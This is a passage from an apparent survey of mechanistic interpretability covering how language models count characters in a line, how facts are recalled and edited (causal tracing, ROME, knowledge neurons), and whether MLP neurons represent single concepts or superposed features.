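The 87 features include 63 whose decoder vectors closely match a neuron's output vector and 24 with weaker matches. Removing the 63 alone left accuracy at 75.2 per cent, and removing the 24 alone had no noticeable effect, but removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6 per cent. The 24 therefore seem to carry enough of the sum to act as a partial backup, although Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artifacts of incomplete training.

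### Counting characters in a line

Models track quantities in ordinary text as well as in arithmetic questions like those above. Many documents have lines of a fixed width, and to predict a line break, a model has to determine how many characters the line already contains and whether the next word will fit. It receives only tokens, without their lengths in characters.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in a line of text in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025. They used a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns features shared across layers. Ten of its features track the position in the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider further along the line. At most positions, two neighbouring features are active.

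They also averaged the residual stream for every count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. The ten features are points spaced along this curve, and mixtures of neighbouring features reproduce the positions between them. Removing the six-dimensional space greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Replacing the average for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line.

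Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. If the 150 counts lay along a straight line, the model would have to place neighbours very close together or make the vectors for the largest counts very long, and normalisation would remove most differences in length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with vectors of moderate length. It also lets an attention head rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width just before the line is full.

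MLP blocks play a smaller part here than in addition. Attention heads affect the character count about four times as much as MLPs do, and Gurnee and colleagues left MLPs out of their account of how the model computes it. The curve may also matter less in other models or at other widths. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), ablating a helix fitted to the character count in layer 5 had little effect at normal line widths, though the errors grew for wider lines.

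### Line-position neurons in Gemma 3 4B

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that track character counts by wrapping passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters. For each neuron and transcoder feature in Gemma 3 4B, they plotted average activity against position in the line. Of the eight features with the cleanest peaks in layer 20, seven each follow the curve of a single neuron, and six of those also have weights that match the neuron's. One neuron accounts for two positions, one with its positive activations and the other with its negative ones.

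The match is much weaker outside this selection. Across all layers, 142 features passed a looser test for a peak, and only 27 were neuron features. These appear from layer 18 onwards, where the average activations form a clear spiral. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the curve appears in the first few layers. In Gemma, the directions for character count affect line breaks more in layers 0 to 5, and ablating the peaked neurons in the later layers reduced line-break accuracy only slightly. The seven matches show that neurons can represent positions on a curve, but not that Gemma relies mainly on these neurons to break lines.

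### When one variable needs many units

Ten line-position features jointly represent a single number, the count of characters so far in the line. A count of 50 has no unit of its own, so the model represents it through the relative activations of neighbouring features. A method that looks for one concept per unit would describe one of these features as "35 to 55 characters into the line". That description could be accurate and score well in the usual tests, but it would leave out the feature's role in the joint representation.

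This changes how to interpret an ablation. Suppose one feature peaks at 45 characters and the next at 55, and both are half active at 50. Removing the second leaves a vector that points in the direction for 45 characters, so the model would act as if the line were shorter. Someone who treated each feature as a separate concept might instead expect the model to lose the position information. Doubling both activations would not double the count, because the count depends on the vector's direction. The six period-5 neurons in Llama pose the same problem, since each one's effect on the answer depends on the activations of the other five.

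Gurnee and colleagues call the added complexity of explaining such a variable through separate features a "complexity tax". They still needed the features to find the curve. They had first looked for the mechanism with probes and patching, but did not know which quantities to look for or where. To plot the curve, they then needed the exact character count at every token. Such values are easy to calculate for line lengths and sums, but researchers have no comparable measurement for most of what a language model represents.

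## Case study: recalling facts

A model can work out 36 + 59 from a rule, but it has to memorise during training that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Facts are therefore a good test of what MLP blocks store. Researchers have argued since 2022 about where a model keeps a fact and whether "storing" is the right word.

### The account from 2022 and 2023

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The tokeniser splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so "le" is the last token of the subject. According to the account that researchers developed in 2022 and 2023, the model answers in three steps:

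1. In the first layers, attention moves information about the earlier parts of the name to "le", the first position where the whole name is available.
2. Early and middle MLP blocks at "le" add properties of the Space Needle to the residual stream, including its city.
3. In later layers, attention heads at "of" copy the city from "le" to the end of the prompt, and the model answers "Seattle".

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so nothing computed at "le" can depend on the later words "is in the city of". If the account is right, the MLP blocks at "le" add properties without any information about which of them is needed to complete the prompt.

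### Causal tracing

The best-known evidence for the second step comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer tell what the subject is.
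3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put a clean activation back at one position and layer.

The effect of that activation is

P(Seattle, with noise and the activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

An ablation tests whether the model needs a component, while causal tracing tests whether restoring the component's clean activation is enough to recover the answer after noise has suppressed it. When Hase, Bansal and colleagues traced the Space Needle prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3 to 0.1 per cent.

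Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, as expected if it copies the answer there. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, so the method identifies a range of layers rather than a single block.

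In a second experiment, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked almost as well as before. A clean vector in an early layer therefore helps only if the next MLP blocks can process it, and by the higher layers those blocks have already added their outputs to the stream. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values produced no such pattern.

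Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at its last token. They also conjectured that any of these blocks could store any fact equally well.

### Rewriting a fact in the weights

To test this, they tried to write a new fact into a single block. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the output matrix W_out as a memory whose input k is the vector of all the block's neuron activations. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they follow three steps:

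1. Record the neuron activations at "le" in texts that end with "Space Needle" after 50 different random openings. The average is the key, k*.
2. Search for a block output that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes what it predicts after "Space Needle is a". This is the value, v*.
3. Change the matrix so that k* now produces v*:

W_new = W_out + (v* − W_out k*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*) · k*)

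C is the average of k kᵀ over a sample of Wikipedia text. For any other input k, the edit changes the block's output by

s × (v* − W_out k*), where s = ((C⁻¹k*) · k) / ((C⁻¹k*) · k*)

For the Space Needle, s is 1 and the block outputs exactly v*. For a subject with an s of 0.05, the output includes a twentieth of the change. The factor C⁻¹ keeps s small for activation patterns common in ordinary text.

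ROME doesn't change the reading weights, so "Space Needle" still activates the same neurons in that block. Instead, it adds a multiple of the same vector to the output vector of every neuron with a nonzero entry in C⁻¹k*. The new fact is stored in a pattern across the layer rather than in any one neuron, so Meng and colleagues depart from the view that each neuron is a separate memory.

On a test set of 10,000 statements, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2 per cent of the time before editing with ROME and 99.8 per cent after. Fine-tuning one layer achieved 99.6 per cent, so the high score is weak evidence of how the model stores facts. The better evidence is that ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts and did not change answers about other subjects. On a harder set of invented facts, each of the other methods Meng and colleagues tried did only one of these two things well.

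MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads its changes over several layers and can edit up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023). A ROME edit is detectable because it is a simple rank-one change. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use this change to identify the edited layer.

### Edits that work in the wrong layer

If ROME works by changing the place where the model stores a fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase and colleagues checked this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Edits to this model usually change layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts outside that range, for example in layers 16 to 20.

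Tracing barely helped predict where an edit would succeed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. In layer 6, the default for ROME, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

One reason is that ROME nearly always works, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. In every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the greatest possible increase in the new answer's probability. But that can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still never added more than 3.2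 percentage points.

They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." That is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured. But the result does refute the common argument that a successful edit confirms where the model had stored the fact. The tracing results still hold, because they concern where the activations carry information about the answer, not where an intervention works best.

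Overriding a fact can also leave it in the model. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### Knowledge neurons and their critics

Also in 2022, Dai and colleagues made the bolder claim that integrated gradients could trace each fact to between two and five MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. Setting these neurons to zero made the correct answer less likely and left other tokens largely unaffected.

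*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar and found that it works just as well. The test sentences were ones such as "Carl cures those horses", where "those" has to agree with "horses". In BERT, the search found one neuron in layer 9 for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". It found a neuron in layer 10 for 93 per cent of the pairings with "this" and 75 per cent of the pairings with "that".

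Suppressing the plural neuron made "two", "both" and "several" less likely before plural nouns. It had the same effect on "scattered", which isn't a plural word ("scattered rioting" is fine) but tends to occur with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues take this to mean that the neuron tracks which words occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Suppressing the neurons also rarely changed the outcome, reversing at most 5.2 per cent of BERT's choices between the right and the wrong form. For facts, an earlier evaluation by other researchers found that editing knowledge neurons produced the desired answer in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

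Niu and colleagues then turned to ROME, whose edits do change the answer nearly every time. The trouble is how little else changes:

| Edit to GPT-2 XL | What the edited model still does |
|---|---|
| The capital of Canada is Rome | Continues "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" |
| To treat a toothache, see a lawyer | Recommends a dentist for "tooth pain" |
| "The authors near the taxi drivers" takes "is" | Uses "are" after "The pilots near the dancers" |

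They also cite a test of whether an edit changes the facts that follow from it. If an edit changes where the computer scientist Watts Humphrey studied from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin. Editing methods passed about 50 per cent of such tests, compared with 90 per cent of tests that simply rephrased the edited fact.

Niu and colleagues conclude from all this that MLP blocks hold "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. The failures are good evidence that an edited model doesn't believe its new fact in any ordinary sense, but they are weaker evidence against a lookup, which would fail in much the same way. ROME stores "Rome" under the activation pattern for "Canada", and a prompt that starts with "Ottawa" never produces that pattern. "Toothache" and "tooth pain" may produce different patterns too. The dispute is therefore partly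 about what counts as knowledge.

They also traced grammatical agreement and found that the early stage in the MLPs and the late stage in attention were no longer distinct. Many individual facts didn't show the two stages either. The separation described in the 2022 account seems to be an average pattern that many individual prompts don't follow.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

None of this work explains how the neurons turn a name into a fact. In *Fact Finding*, a series of Google DeepMind posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this for one narrow case. They gave Pythia 2.8B prompts of the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

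They first simplified the model as much as they could. For athletes whose names have two tokens, attention in layers 0 and 1 adds the first name to the surname's position. The MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6 then transform the residual stream there so that a linear classifier can read the athlete's sport from it after layer 6. The simplified model still gave the right sport for 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes. These results mostly supported the general account from 2022 and 2023, and left the five MLP blocks to be explained.

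These blocks can't simply add up evidence from the two names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, but this says nothing about a Michael Duncan. For any linear function f,

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

so a linear function that gives both players a high basketball score has to give one to at least one of the invented names as well. The blocks need something like a logical AND.

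A single ReLU neuron can compute an AND, with an activation of ReLU(first name is Michael + surname is Jordan − 1). The simplest hypothesis was therefore that many neurons each recognise a number of full names in one step and write everything the model knows about those athletes. Three experiments went against it:

- The five blocks should then work in parallel. But cutting the paths between them, especially those from layer 2, did considerable damage.
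- The same neurons should matter for every fact about one person. But for nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons' effects were almost uncorrelated from one fact to the next, except for two facts that were both years.
- The neurons that pass the sport on to later attention should compute the AND themselves. The team measured this by taking a neuron's average activation on the full name, subtracting its averages on names that share only one half, and adding back its average on names that share neither. This gives 1 for a perfect AND and 0 for a linear neuron. In the median neuron, only about 23 per cent of the effect arose at its own nonlinearity. The rest was already in its input.

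Under their second hypothesis, the first blocks would scramble each name into a nearly random vector, as a hash function does, so that the vector for Michael Jordan no longer resembles the one for Michael Smith. Later blocks would then look up the scrambled vectors. The first blocks do remove about 60 to 70 per cent of the linear structure. But if they only scrambled the names, a classifier could not predict the athlete's sport until the lookup began, and its accuracy instead rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A looser version, in which scrambling and lookup overlap, fits the evidence, but the researchers found it extremely hard to test.

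One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognisable role. It was more active on baseball players than on the other athletes, and replacing its activation with its mean raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It looked polysemantic, since it was also active on "External" in "External links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader pointed out that the activity on "goal" makes sense because the neuron makes American football less likely as well as making baseball more likely, and American football has no goalkeepers.

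Nanda and colleagues essentially gave up after six to seven months of full-time work. They argue that this isn't surprising for pure memorisation. An algorithm such as addition has intermediate results that researchers can look for, but a network that knows Tim Duncan's sport can't use it to recall George Brett's, so it doesn't need readable intermediate steps. The team recommends treating the early blocks as a black box that turns a name into a vector of properties, much as the embedding matrix does for a single token, and studying how later layers use that vector.

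Their experiments rule out both hypotheses in the strict forms they tested, but a readable description could still exist. The five blocks have about 50,000 neurons, and 1,500 facts are too few to determine what so many neurons do.

### How to store more facts than neurons

The researchers also suspected that large models know more facts than they have neurons. This is possible if each fact depends on a combination of neurons and each neuron helps store many facts. In the toy example below, four neurons store the locations of six landmarks. Each landmark activates two neurons, and each neuron's output vector adds 1 to the logits of three cities. The last column shows what happens for the Space Needle, which activates neurons 1 and 2.

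| Landmark | City | Neurons that promote the city | City's logit for the Space Needle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | Seattle | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Eiffel Tower | Paris | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| Colosseum | Rome | 1 and 4 | 1 |
| Brandenburg Gate | Berlin | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| Big Ben | London | 2 and 4 | 1 |
| Parthenon | Athens | 3 and 4 | 0 |

Two neurons together store the Space Needle's location. Neuron 1 raises the logits of Seattle, Paris and Rome, neuron 2 raises those of Seattle, Berlin and London, and only Seattle is raised by both. With 100 neurons there are 4,950 pairs, so the same scheme can store the locations of 4,950 landmarks in different cities. The scheme fails if two landmarks are active at once. The Space Needle and the Parthenon together would activate all four neurons and give every city a logit of 2. Facts about named subjects suit the scheme because a model rarely has to look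 up two subjects at the same token.

Using more neurons per fact also makes the memory harder to damage. Suppose each landmark activates ten neurons and shares at most five of them with any other landmark. The right city then scores 10 and every other city scores at most 5, so someone would have to remove at least five neurons before a wrong city could tie with the right one.

Recent work shows how far this idea goes. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, built MLPs to store given facts instead of probing trained ones. In July 2026, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, found a much simpler recipe that needs no training. The MLP is gated but has no SiLU, and its reading weights are random numbers. Write φ(x) for the vector of neuron activations, k_i for the vector of subject i, v_i for the vector of its answer and F for the number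 of facts. The output matrix is then

W_down = (v_1 φ(k_1)ᵀ + v_2 φ(k_2)ᵀ + … + v_F φ(k_F)ᵀ) / F

For a query q, the MLP returns a mixture of all the stored answers, with weight φ(k_i) · φ(q) / F on v_i. With random reading weights, each neuron contributes (k_i · q)² to the dot product on average, so the average weight on v_i is also (k_i · q)². For vectors of length 1, the right subject's answer gets an average weight of 1, and the answer for a subject with a cosine of 0.1 to the query gets 0.01. Squaring greatly reduces the weights of the wrong answers, and adding neurons brings the actual weights closer to these averages.

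Garcia and colleagues prove that the number of weights needed grows as F log F if the vectors are spread evenly in all directions. No method can improve on that rate, because picking one of F answers for each of F subjects takes F log₂ F bits. Each of a neuron's vectors has one weight per dimension of the stream, so a wide model can need far fewer neurons than facts. In their experiments, MLPs trained by gradient descent were still 6 to 10 times more efficient than the constructed ones. The construction also tolerates limited noise in the query, which matters because attention never delivers a subject's vector perfectly.

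Garcia and colleagues leave open whether trained language models store facts this way. But the construction shows that efficient storage doesn't require readable neurons. With random reading weights, each neuron responds to an arbitrary mixture of subjects, so listing those subjects would explain nothing.

### Many neurons with related meanings

In trained models, the neurons behind a fact seem to be less arbitrary. Shone and Dunlap's third finding is that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The need to change many neurons is evidence against knowledge neurons in the original sense, with two to five neurons per fact. It is also what one would expect from a memory that uses overlapping combinations of neurons, like the one with ten neurons per landmark.

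The groups of cities in the toy example were arbitrary, but they could have had meanings. One neuron might promote places in the Pacific Northwest and another might promote large American cities. Together they would favour Seattle, although neither is about the Space Needle. Shone and Dunlap describe facts as recalled through several interpretable paths, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

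The neuron described earlier in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, which adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author, shows why earlier researchers may have missed this. Someone who looked only at its inputs would probably call it polysemantic, although its output is the same in both cases. It would be just as wrong to say that it stores either fact, because other components must first determine that the answer is John. The neuron fits Niu and colleagues' description quite well in that it contributes a token that many facts share.

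One neuron picked as an illustration can't show how common such cases are. This one is also near the end of a 32-layer model, where neurons tend to help output an answer. The athlete study was about a much earlier step, in which the model maps the tokens of a name to the right properties. Neurons for the Pacific Northwest and for large cities would explain how the model arrives at "Seattle" once they are active, but not why the words "Space Needle" activate them. Nobody has yet explained that step neuron by neuron in a language model.

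## How far neurons correspond to single concepts

Whether the "John" neuron counts as polysemantic depends on whether we judge it by its inputs or its output. Choices like this explain much of the dispute over whether neurons are good units for describing a language model. In 2023, much of the field considered them the wrong units. By the end of 2026, several groups had argued that they are good ones, and others had objected.

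### The case against neurons

A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in other vision models respond to pairs such as poetry and dice. Before these examples, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

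Neurons in language models seemed to correspond less well to single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, October 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A rater scored the model's neurons out of 14, and the median score was 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. In the same year, GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 1.7 per cent.

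Sparse probing gave similar results. In this method, researchers train a classifier to recognise a concept, such as French text, from the activations of only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, the concept may have its own neuron. In the Pythia models, some concepts had their own neurons, but many neurons were polysemantic, and small combinations of them recovered concepts that no single neuron represented cleanly.

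Superposition offered an explanation for this. Language models store information about millions of people, places and idioms, so researchers found it natural to assume that these models represent more features than a layer has neurons, although one neuron per feature would be very convenient, as Elhage and colleagues remark.

That assumption is hard to check, because the number of features depends on what counts as one. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a library with books in three genres and four languages. To describe all 12 kinds of book, a model needs only seven features, three for genre and four for language. A layer can therefore distinguish far more things than it has neurons without using any neuron for two unrelated purposes.

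### Polysemanticity without superposition

Polysemanticity describes what neurons respond to, and superposition is only one possible cause of it, as the earlier example of rotated features showed. Even if the world contains ten million features, a layer with 10,000 neurons might represent only ten of them. That layer would have no superposition, even if each of its neurons responded to several features.

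Multiplication shows how this can happen. A plain ReLU layer can approximate x × y from the squares of x + y and x − y, using the same identity as for gated neurons. Some neurons respond to x + y and others to x − y. A neuron that responds to x + y receives the same input when x = 4 and y = 0 as when x = 0 and y = 4. Someone who varied x and y separately would conclude that the neuron responds to two unrelated things, although the layer represents just two features and has plenty of neurons for them.

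A neuron can also track a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. A commenter on the same post imagines someone who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so this person calls it polysemantic. This actually happened with the modular multiplication network described earlier, whose neurons looked mixed until the researchers replaced each number with its exponent.

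None of this shows that superposition is rare. The post says superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models, and acknowledges having no concrete example of a language model where something else is responsible.

### Superposition in the stream and among neurons

A model can have superposition in the residual stream without having it among the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular to each other. But within one layer, each of the 14,336 neurons has its own axis, so superposition there would mean that the layer computes more than 14,336 features.

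Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons, arguing mainly that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

Interference is easier to remove if it arises before a neuron's threshold than after it, as a rough calculation shows. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. If 100 other features of equal strength are active, their interference on any one reading is typically about 0.16 of a feature's strength. A neuron that serves only one feature can remove nearly all of this with a threshold of 0.5. If the feature instead depends on ten neurons that also serve other features, some of those neurons write a fraction of the wrong output to the stream whenever one of the other features is active. The threshold can't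 remove this noise because it arises afterward, and every later layer would add more.

Linsefors adds that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The argument applies to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity needs no compression anywhere.

How much interference is tolerable depends on the task, though. In Garcia and colleagues' constructed fact memory, every neuron responds to an arbitrary mixture of subjects, yet the right answer still scores highest because the errors of many neurons largely average out. Looking up one subject at a time may be the easiest case for this scheme. Linsefors's argument is stronger for computations where many features are active at once.

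Linsefors also cites the weight decomposition VPD, which found fewer live MLP components than neurons in a four-layer model. This is weak evidence, because VPD can use fewer components than there are features, as in the earlier example where two components reproduced the matrix for three features in a plane. The low count could also mean that the small model has spare capacity, in which case both sides would expect little superposition among its neurons.

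Even if every neuron corresponded to a single concept, the network as a whole would not be readable, because interference weights would still connect the neurons. Turner and colleagues, who studied these weights, still described neurons as polysemantic in August 2026.

### A new reading of the vision evidence

Two months later, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known examples. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, had helped produce several of those examples and had started the OpenAI project that explained GPT-2's neurons. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

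One of these examples is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. In it, a car feature connects to a group of dog-detecting neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah concluded that the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. If nothing recovers the car feature, the network isn't storing it there in any useful sense. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the required kind.

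Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neuron in the original network's last layer was easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the retrained network. The essay attributes the mixed neurons in the original network to architectural faults that overloaded the late layers, and to weak tools that made those layers look even less coherent than they were.

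The more telling experiment varied the network's size over a 300-fold range. Cammarata reports that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, rather than combining more unrelated things as superposition would predict. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger networks separate neurons responded to specific kinds. The experiment tests the two explanations directly, but in an image classifier, which needs to separate far fewer concepts than a language model has to represent.

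### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new triggers during training, each related to one it already had. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself". A list of its top examples would show both "iy" and "do it yourself", which seem unrelated unless the reader knows that "diy" connects them.

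Under recursive generalization, a neuron's triggers are related, so a researcher who knows one of them can look for the rest among similar inputs. This strategy is much less useful when the cause is superposition, because the network puts features together if they rarely interfere, and a researcher can learn almost nothing about the other triggers from knowing one.

A long enough chain of associations can link almost any two ideas, so a judge looking for a connection between cats and cars may well find one. Following a neuron through training, as Cammarata did, gives better evidence, because the intermediate trigger should appear before the later one. A further control would be to mix the triggers of randomly paired neurons and count how often the same judge finds a connection.

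### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one main job each. Counting poles separately is reasonable for gated neurons, whose two signs have different triggers and opposite effects. But if the two poles of a neuron were independent, only about 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

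Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the exact figure. It depends on the layer's depth, how broadly one defines a job, and above all how many weak activations one includes. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people associated with him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Counting these weak activations as separate jobs lowers the percentage. When Cammarata considered only strong activations in a few small samples, about 97 per cent of neurons did not respond to arbitrary mixtures of concepts.

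Tools can also make the figure too low. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated, but they occurred where "boat" was the next word. The tool missed this because it used only the text before each token. Such a tool would miss the pattern in the "John" neuron for the same reason.

GPT-2 XL, which has plain neurons, was scored on how well a description predicted activations token by token, whereas the test in the newer audits is whether the triggers belong together. The gap between 1.7 and 90 per cent therefore does not measure how much cleaner neurons have become. The pseudonymous team inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90 per cent claim.

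### Modes instead of meanings

Tigges and colleagues, whose paper accompanies Cammarata's essay, tried to avoid arguments about which triggers are related. They describe three ways neurons could have turned out to be unusable: they might have no identifiable role except in groups, they might respond strongly to things that no short description covers, or they might be impossible to describe precisely enough to predict their activations. The prediction tests described earlier address the third possibility.

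For the other two, they studied the circuits around each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On a given text, they traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped similar circuits into modes. A neuron with one mode does the same job wherever it matters, even if the texts differ in subject.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the rest. When several modes mattered, there were only a few. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. They claim only that a short description covers a neuron's important activations.

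Describing neurons by their modes replaces the problem of defining a concept with that of defining a mode. For example, a neuron active on both "diy" and "do it yourself" would receive its input from different earlier neurons in each case, but later neurons might use its output in the same way. Whether this counts as one mode or two depends on how the clustering weighs inputs against outputs. The criterion of "overwhelmingly more causal effect" also allows a neuron to have other uses, as long as they rarely matter on the sampled texts.

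### How many neurons a model needs per token

In the ablation described earlier, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the experts that the router had chosen, leaving 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer, plus the whole shared expert. The loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

According to inneratom-ai, this procedure leaves about 18 per cent of the model's active neurons on, counting the shared expert. If all the active neurons are ranked together instead, the model needs only 12 per cent of them to stay within the same rise in loss. The simulation results cover at most half of that 12 per cent, because they apply only to the top and bottom 3 per cent of each neuron's activations.

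The 23 models that the same team tested under this limit include 17 dense models and six mixtures of experts, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four dense families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
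| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of the increase comes from depth, since the smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The number of neurons needed per layer still rises about sixfold.

These counts show how long a complete explanation of one prediction would be, but not whether each neuron represents a single concept. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token, each with a single clear meaning, or 300 neurons with several meanings each. Sparse activity doesn't rule out superposition. In Elhage and colleagues' toy network, superposition appeared only when features were rarely active. The title of inneratom-ai's post, *LLMs are not already clean*, therefore goes beyond the post's evidence unless "clean" means sparse.

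A small average rise in loss can also hide large errors. For a model with a loss of 2, a rise of 2.9 per cent is 0.058, which could come from a slight rise on every token, or from a rise of 5.8 on one token in a hundred and no change elsewhere. testingthewaters says such tests should include several kinds of unusual text: gibberish, jailbreaks, the system prompts and guidelines that developers emphasise in training, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt.

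### Does the router do the sorting?

In a mixture of experts, a neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert, which could make the neuron look more selective than it is. For example, if a neuron responds to short words of any kind but its expert receives only computer code, its strongest activations would all be on a few short keywords. Someone describing the neuron from those activations would conclude that it detects those keywords.

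To test this, inneratom-ai counted the distinct tokens that account for a neuron's strongest activations, treating neurons with fewer tokens as more selective. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two models, the team replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from k-means, a standard clustering method. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in these models comes from sorting the tokens.

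The team hasn't repeated the test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends less on the token's identity. Cammarata also reports similar audit results for dense models and mixtures of experts, which would be surprising if routing were the main cause. The router always selects which tokens an expert receives when the model runs, so a description that holds only for those tokens is still a correct description of what the neuron does, though it gives less reason to expect the same from neurons in a dense model.

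### Few neurons write two unrelated concepts

Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the residual stream, again using the Jacobian lens, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a vector that mixed "John" with "Tuesday" would add both whenever the neuron was active. The low figure therefore suggests such vectors are uncommon, at least among neurons active often enough to appear in the sample. This is a problem for the simplest form of the superposition account, in which each neuron writes a mixture and other neurons cancel the unwanted parts.

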